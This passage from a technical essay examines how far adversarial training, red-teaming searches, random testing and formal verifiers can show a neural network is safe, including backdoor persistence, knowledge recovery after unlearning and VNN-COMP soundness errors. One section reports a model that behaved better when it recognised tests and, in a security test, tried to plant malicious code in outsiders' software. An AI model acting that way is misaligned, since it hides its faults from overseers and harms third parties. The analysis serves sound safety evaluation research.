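The repair was less complete for another backdoor, whose score with the trigger rose from −4.6 to about zero, compared with 3.9 without it. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the developers of a real system might not know what harmful behaviour to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor triggered by prompts suggesting the year was 2024.

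The same study also gives evidence against complete removal. The team trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had been trained to forget without activation shifts, and 59.9% in those trained with them. Much of the knowledge had evidently remained in the models. Retraining is a different test from an attack in conversation, but neither should recover knowledge that has been completely removed.

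Redwood's results are also mixed. Classifiers trained on earlier attacks were also better at resisting later kinds. But new attacks that defeated the final classifier worked almost as well on its predecessors. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that most of the final classifier's remaining failures had been there from the start, and three rounds of attacks had not found them.

If training fixes only failures that resemble the attacks used, training on more varied attacks should help. Hu and colleagues found that training on 16 diffusion prompts for each harmful behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of new diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective prompts left the model more vulnerable than training on a single effective one.

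Chen and colleagues build variety into the search. Their method learns many activation shifts at once and measures each shift's average effect on a deeper layer. It then maximises the *nuclear norm* of the matrix whose columns are these effects. This norm is higher when the effects are large and point in different directions. Two effects of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. In one experiment, training on the 64 most varied shifts protected a model as well as training on all 512.

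The clearest gain was against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama-3-8B, four earlier methods lowered the attack's average harmfulness score only from 22 to about 19 out of 100, while the new method lowered it to 8. The model trained with the new method also wrongly refused fewer borderline requests (19.5%), though it had trained on other requests from the same collection. Some of the learned shifts had produced code-like replies during training, so the attack was not entirely new to the model. The result suggests that wider coverage helps, but does not show that it removes the underlying fault.

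### When a model recognises the test

These measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose a model identifies 90% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 1%. If further training raises the identification rate to 99%, the measured failure rate falls to 0.1%, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it does not identify as tests. As with hidden gradients in image classifiers, the failures are harder to find but no less common. Monitoring the model in use could still catch some of them, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

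Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes the model's behaviour. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the audit linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

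This uncertainty arose after a July 2026 security test by AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to people outside the test. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

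Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat a model's attacks as important evidence of a fault even if its reasoning mentions a simulation, rather than dismiss them as they would a spurious counterexample. When the researchers recreated the incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

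## What a search that finds nothing shows

When attackers stop finding failures in a language model, its developers can report only that the search found nothing. Engineers who check smaller networks can follow an empty search with a proof attempt, which may itself run out of time. People often confuse the three possible results:

- *Proved*: a sound verifier ruled out a violation for every allowed input.
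- *Not falsified*: a search used up its budget without finding a violation.
- *Timed out*: a verifier reached its time limit with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

VNN-COMP scores a timeout the same as "unknown". But a complete verifier that timed out might settle the property with more time, whereas an incomplete verifier that returned "unknown" would probably return it again.

Each result needs different details before anyone else can interpret or repeat it.

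| Result | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| All three | the property and network files, the tool's exact version and settings, the hardware and the number format |
| Proved | whether the tool is sound for the arithmetic the deployed network uses, and where to find the written proof, if there is one |
| Not falsified | the search method, how it draws random inputs, the budget per run, the number of runs, the seeds, and the closest any run came to a violation |
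| Timed out | the time limit and the best guaranteed bound so far |

The hardware matters even for a proof. For example, PyRAT's developers describe the verifier as sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but it can also use a graphics processor.

Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust, as a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues shows. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller input change, the verifier proved 66.04% of images robust for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the same network, it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The first network is more robust by almost six percentage points if every image that timed out has a counterexample,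 but the wider one is ahead, 74.61% to 72.62%, if none of them does.

### How much random testing can show

Suppose that a share r of all inputs violates a property, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. All n pass with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

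The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below this limit, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A hundred tests without a failure give an upper limit of 2.95%. An upper limit of one in a million requires about three million tests without a failure.

A low limit on the failure rate does not rule out a simple input that causes failure. The transmission requirement AT1 requires speed to stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds. Khandait and colleagues report ten runs of random sampling on AT1, each with 1,500 simulations, and none found a failure. If the 15,000 tests are independent, the limit is 0.0002, or one signal in 5,000. Yet Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that full throttle without braking violates AT1.

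Both results are correct, because a limit on how often random signals fail does not rule out a failure. Suppose a violation requires each of five control points to fall in a particular tenth of its range. One random signal in 100,000 does this, so 15,000 simulations would have only a 14% chance of including one. But real drivers do not choose control points at random, and holding the throttle open is ordinary. Even where the limit applies, a rate of 0.0002 would allow 200 failures in a million drives.

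The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. If all ten AT1 runs had used the same random seed, they would have repeated the same 1,500 signals, and the limit would be ten times higher. A report should therefore list the seeds.

Selective reporting also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. The chance that at least one version passes every test is 64%, and a report on that version alone would look reassuring. Retesting a repaired network on the inputs used to repair it invalidates the calculation too, because training has already fitted the network to those inputs.

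### Searches that choose their own tests

Most falsifiers use earlier results to choose the next test, so their tests are not independent random draws. The two-neuron network f from the first section gives an extreme case. A gradient attack on the false claim f ≤ 1.5 never moves if it starts in the flat triangle, so after 1,500 steps it has tested the same input 1,500 times. With n = 1,500, the formula would give a failure rate of at most 0.2%, but f exceeds 1.5 on 9/64 of the square, or 14%.

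Better searches do move through the input space, but they concentrate their tests where failures seem more likely. This can make them far more effective than random sampling, as the AT1 results show. But when such a search finds nothing, the number of tests no longer gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail.

Engineers can instead treat each complete run as one test. If ten independent runs of a search all find nothing, the chance that another run of the same search succeeds is below 26%, with 95% confidence. That figure describes the search more than the machine. For example, on the magnet requirement NNx in the free format, ForeSee found no counterexample in ten attempts, while FReaK found one in every attempt. To put an upper limit on the machine's failure rate, engineers can also test it on a fresh random sample whose size and inputs do not depend on the search.

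Even a correct upper limit on the failure rate is of little use against an attacker. The rate describes inputs that arrive at random, but an attacker needs only one bad input, even if it is one in a billion, and can reuse it at will.

### Counting an empty search as a proof

SobolBox, the sampling tool from the first section, answers UNSAT after some searches that find no counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its VNN-COMP 2025 answers as wrong with zero replay tolerance and 437 with a tolerance of 1e-6. The sentence benchmark safeNLP accounted for 403 of the 437.

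α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP instances, with 647 counterexamples and 433 proofs. SobolBox found 215 counterexamples, about a third of the total. Let p again be the share of properties that are false and q the share of those that the search refutes. When the search finds nothing, the property is true with probability

(1 − p) / (1 − p·q).

With p = 0.60 and q = 0.33, a property has a 50% chance of being true after a search finds nothing, only ten points more than the 40% chance before the search. The lenient scoring gave a similar result, with 413 of SobolBox's UNSAT answers on this benchmark accepted and 403 answers counted as wrong.

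The same search would look much more reliable where failures are rare. With p = 0.02 and the same q, 98.7% of the properties that survive the search are true, but 98% of all the properties were true before it. On LinearizeNN, where only one of 60 properties is false, SobolBox got every answer right. SobolBox's label for its UNSAT answers, "high-confidence but unsound", therefore fits some benchmarks far better than others.

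The zero-tolerance score hid most of the problem. On safeNLP's 1,080 instances, it credited SobolBox with 795 UNSAT answers and α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples, so the organisers must have accepted contradictory answers on at least 362. The 2026 rules still allow some contradictions, because a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 1e-4 earns full points but does not make another tool's UNSAT answer wrong.

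SobolBox's developer revised the tool for 2026. It returned no UNSAT answers on safeNLP that year, and the organisers counted only two of its answers as wrong overall. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, it now has a separate search mode that never reports UNSAT.

### Planting failures that attacks miss

Competition organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later traced these unsound results to problems with an external solver.

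Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building networks with known failures that attacks rarely find. They proceeded as follows:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels. For half of them, pick a nearby point, close to the edge of the allowed changes, and give it the wrong label.
2. Train the network to misclassify these planted points, while adversarial training makes it resist attacks everywhere else.
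3. Attack each network and discard every instance on which an attack finds a counterexample.

Two adjustments make the conflicting training goals compatible. The loss stops rewarding a larger error at the planted point once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because attacks would find a larger error more easily. Adversarial training uses the last 300 attack inputs for each example, because training on only the newest tended to undo the protection against earlier ones.

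The final attacks included AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks. Instances without planted counterexamples stayed in the set so that developers could not assume every property was false.

The failures are hard to find because they occupy tiny regions. On one network with 25 inputs, each allowed to change by up to 0.5, the planted points lay an average of 0.00026 from a correctly classified input. A cube extending that far in every direction would fill about 10^(−82) of the allowed box. The real regions may be longer in some directions, but random sampling would still have almost no chance of hitting one.

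Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. On one such network, both tools "proved" all nine false properties when they split on neurons. Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version returned no false proofs, but neither supported the two vision transformers.

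α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. It assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width. In these networks it did not, so the library computed bounds for a different function and gave no warning. The developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases, but the cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. When two verifiers agree, it is therefore worth checking whether they also share code.

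The benchmark also shows why a timeout is weak evidence of safety. On four networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 18 of the 40 ordinary instances and found none of the 36 planted failures. At least 36 of the 58 instances it left unproved were therefore false. The share of false instances would normally be lower, since these networks were designed to hide failures.

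VNN-COMP 2025 used a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, all false. CORA returned UNSAT on 18 and NeuralSAT on 12. These answers earned them 180 and 120 points with zero tolerance, but lost them 2,700 and 1,800 under the lenient rule. The benchmark's designers already knew that every property was false, so the scores did not need to depend on whether another tool's counterexample passed the replay. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore using known answers in future competitions.

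### Estimating how much of the input space fails

Some methods also estimate the share of inputs that fail. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) does this for simulated machines. It divides the space of input signals into regions and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model also used in Bayesian optimisation, in each region. It keeps dividing and sampling until it can classify regions as satisfying or violating the requirement, or until it runs out of simulations. It then gives a 95% confidence range for the share of the space that violates the requirement.

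The range depends on the stated assumption that the robustness value is locally continuous, meaning small changes to an input usually change the value only slightly. The range also depends on how well the fitted models match the machine.

Part-X was the only tool to report such ranges in the 2026 falsification competition. Khandait and colleagues publish them without detailed analysis, but random sampling offers a rough check. Dividing the failures it found by the simulations it used gives a second estimate of the same share. The table compares the two estimates in the fixed input format.

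| Requirement | Part-X, 95% range | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 to 0.056% | no failures in 15,000 |
| AT52 (second gear) | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT6a (speed at low rpm) | 5.8% to 19.4% | 0.6% |
| CC1 (gap between cars) | 28% to 89% | 6.1% |
| CCx (minimum gaps) | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |

Each random estimate is based on ten or fewer failures, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error of that size is too small to explain the differences on AT52, AT6a and CC1. The random estimate falls outside Part-X's range on 15 of the 23 requirements that have both results.

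The ranges from 0 to 0 cannot be right, because Part-X itself found failures of AT52 and CCx in every attempt. If the robustness value is continuous near a clear violation, slightly different inputs also violate the requirement, so the share of violating inputs must be above zero. On AT52, the value jumps between a few fixed levels, which may be hard for a Gaussian process to fit. The steam condenser result is more worrying, because Part-X found no failure and gave a range of 0 to 0 in the free format, although FReaK had found failures in all ten attempts the year before.

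*Conformal prediction* gives a probabilistic guarantee without fitting a model of the failures. NNV includes a method based on it for networks and inputs too large for NNV's exact analysis, and so does its successor, n2v. In the simplest version, a user runs the network on m random inputs and records the largest output. If the next input comes from the same source, each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest output. The chance that the new output exceeds the recorded maximum is therefore at most 1/(m + 1), or 0.1% when m is 999.

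The argument assumes that the old and new inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable with each other, but inputs chosen by an attacker or taken from a new environment are not exchangeable with the old ones. The 0.1% is also an average over possible sets of 999 inputs, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. For f, whose true maximum is 2, the largest of 999 random outputs will almost certainly be slightly below 2. It would then be false to claim that f never exceeds that output, even though the guarantee for random inputs would hold.

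A competition that accepts only SAT, UNSAT and "unknown" gives tools no way to report that a property probably holds. In 2025, NNV returned UNSAT on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The competition report does not separate NNV's probabilistic answers from its proofs, so the mistakes could have come from either. A fourth verdict, "probably holds", reported with the probability and the input distribution, would let readers tell the two apart.

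### When "proved" is wrong

A proof over all inputs avoids these sampling assumptions, but a user still has to trust the program that produced it. The program can have bugs, as auto_LiRPA did in its pooling code, and rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Competition totals are a poor guide to how often programs produce false proofs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, but these figures combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples.

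A verifier with no recorded errors may still have given wrong answers. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built with the AI coding tool Claude Code in about two months, came second in the 2026 competition. The organisers counted none of its 1,947 UNSAT answers in the regular track as wrong. The random-testing formula would put its error rate below about 0.15%, but the benchmarks are not a random sample of the problems users have, and a false proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

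Checkable proofs, like those Marabou wrote for the ACAS Xu networks, reduce how much a user has to trust, because a smaller, separate program checks each step. For the true claim f ≤ 2.5, the written proof could list the three pieces of the square from the earlier example, with guaranteed limits of 1.34, 1.8 and 2.4. The checker would confirm that

1. the pieces cover the whole square,
2. each straight line lies above its ReLU throughout the piece,
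3. the lines add up to the stated limits, and none exceeds 2.5.

How the verifier chose the pieces no longer matters. The first check would catch an error like the one in the aircraft stability proof, whose code skipped 47% of the states. The second would catch the pooling error if the checker calculated pooling correctly, but a checker that used the faulty library would accept the false proof.

Proof checking also has gaps. The checker has to account for rounding in both the proof and the deployed network, and it cannot establish whether the property matches what its author intended. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Until then, the competition asks for evidence of a reported failure but accepts a claim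 of safety without a written proof.
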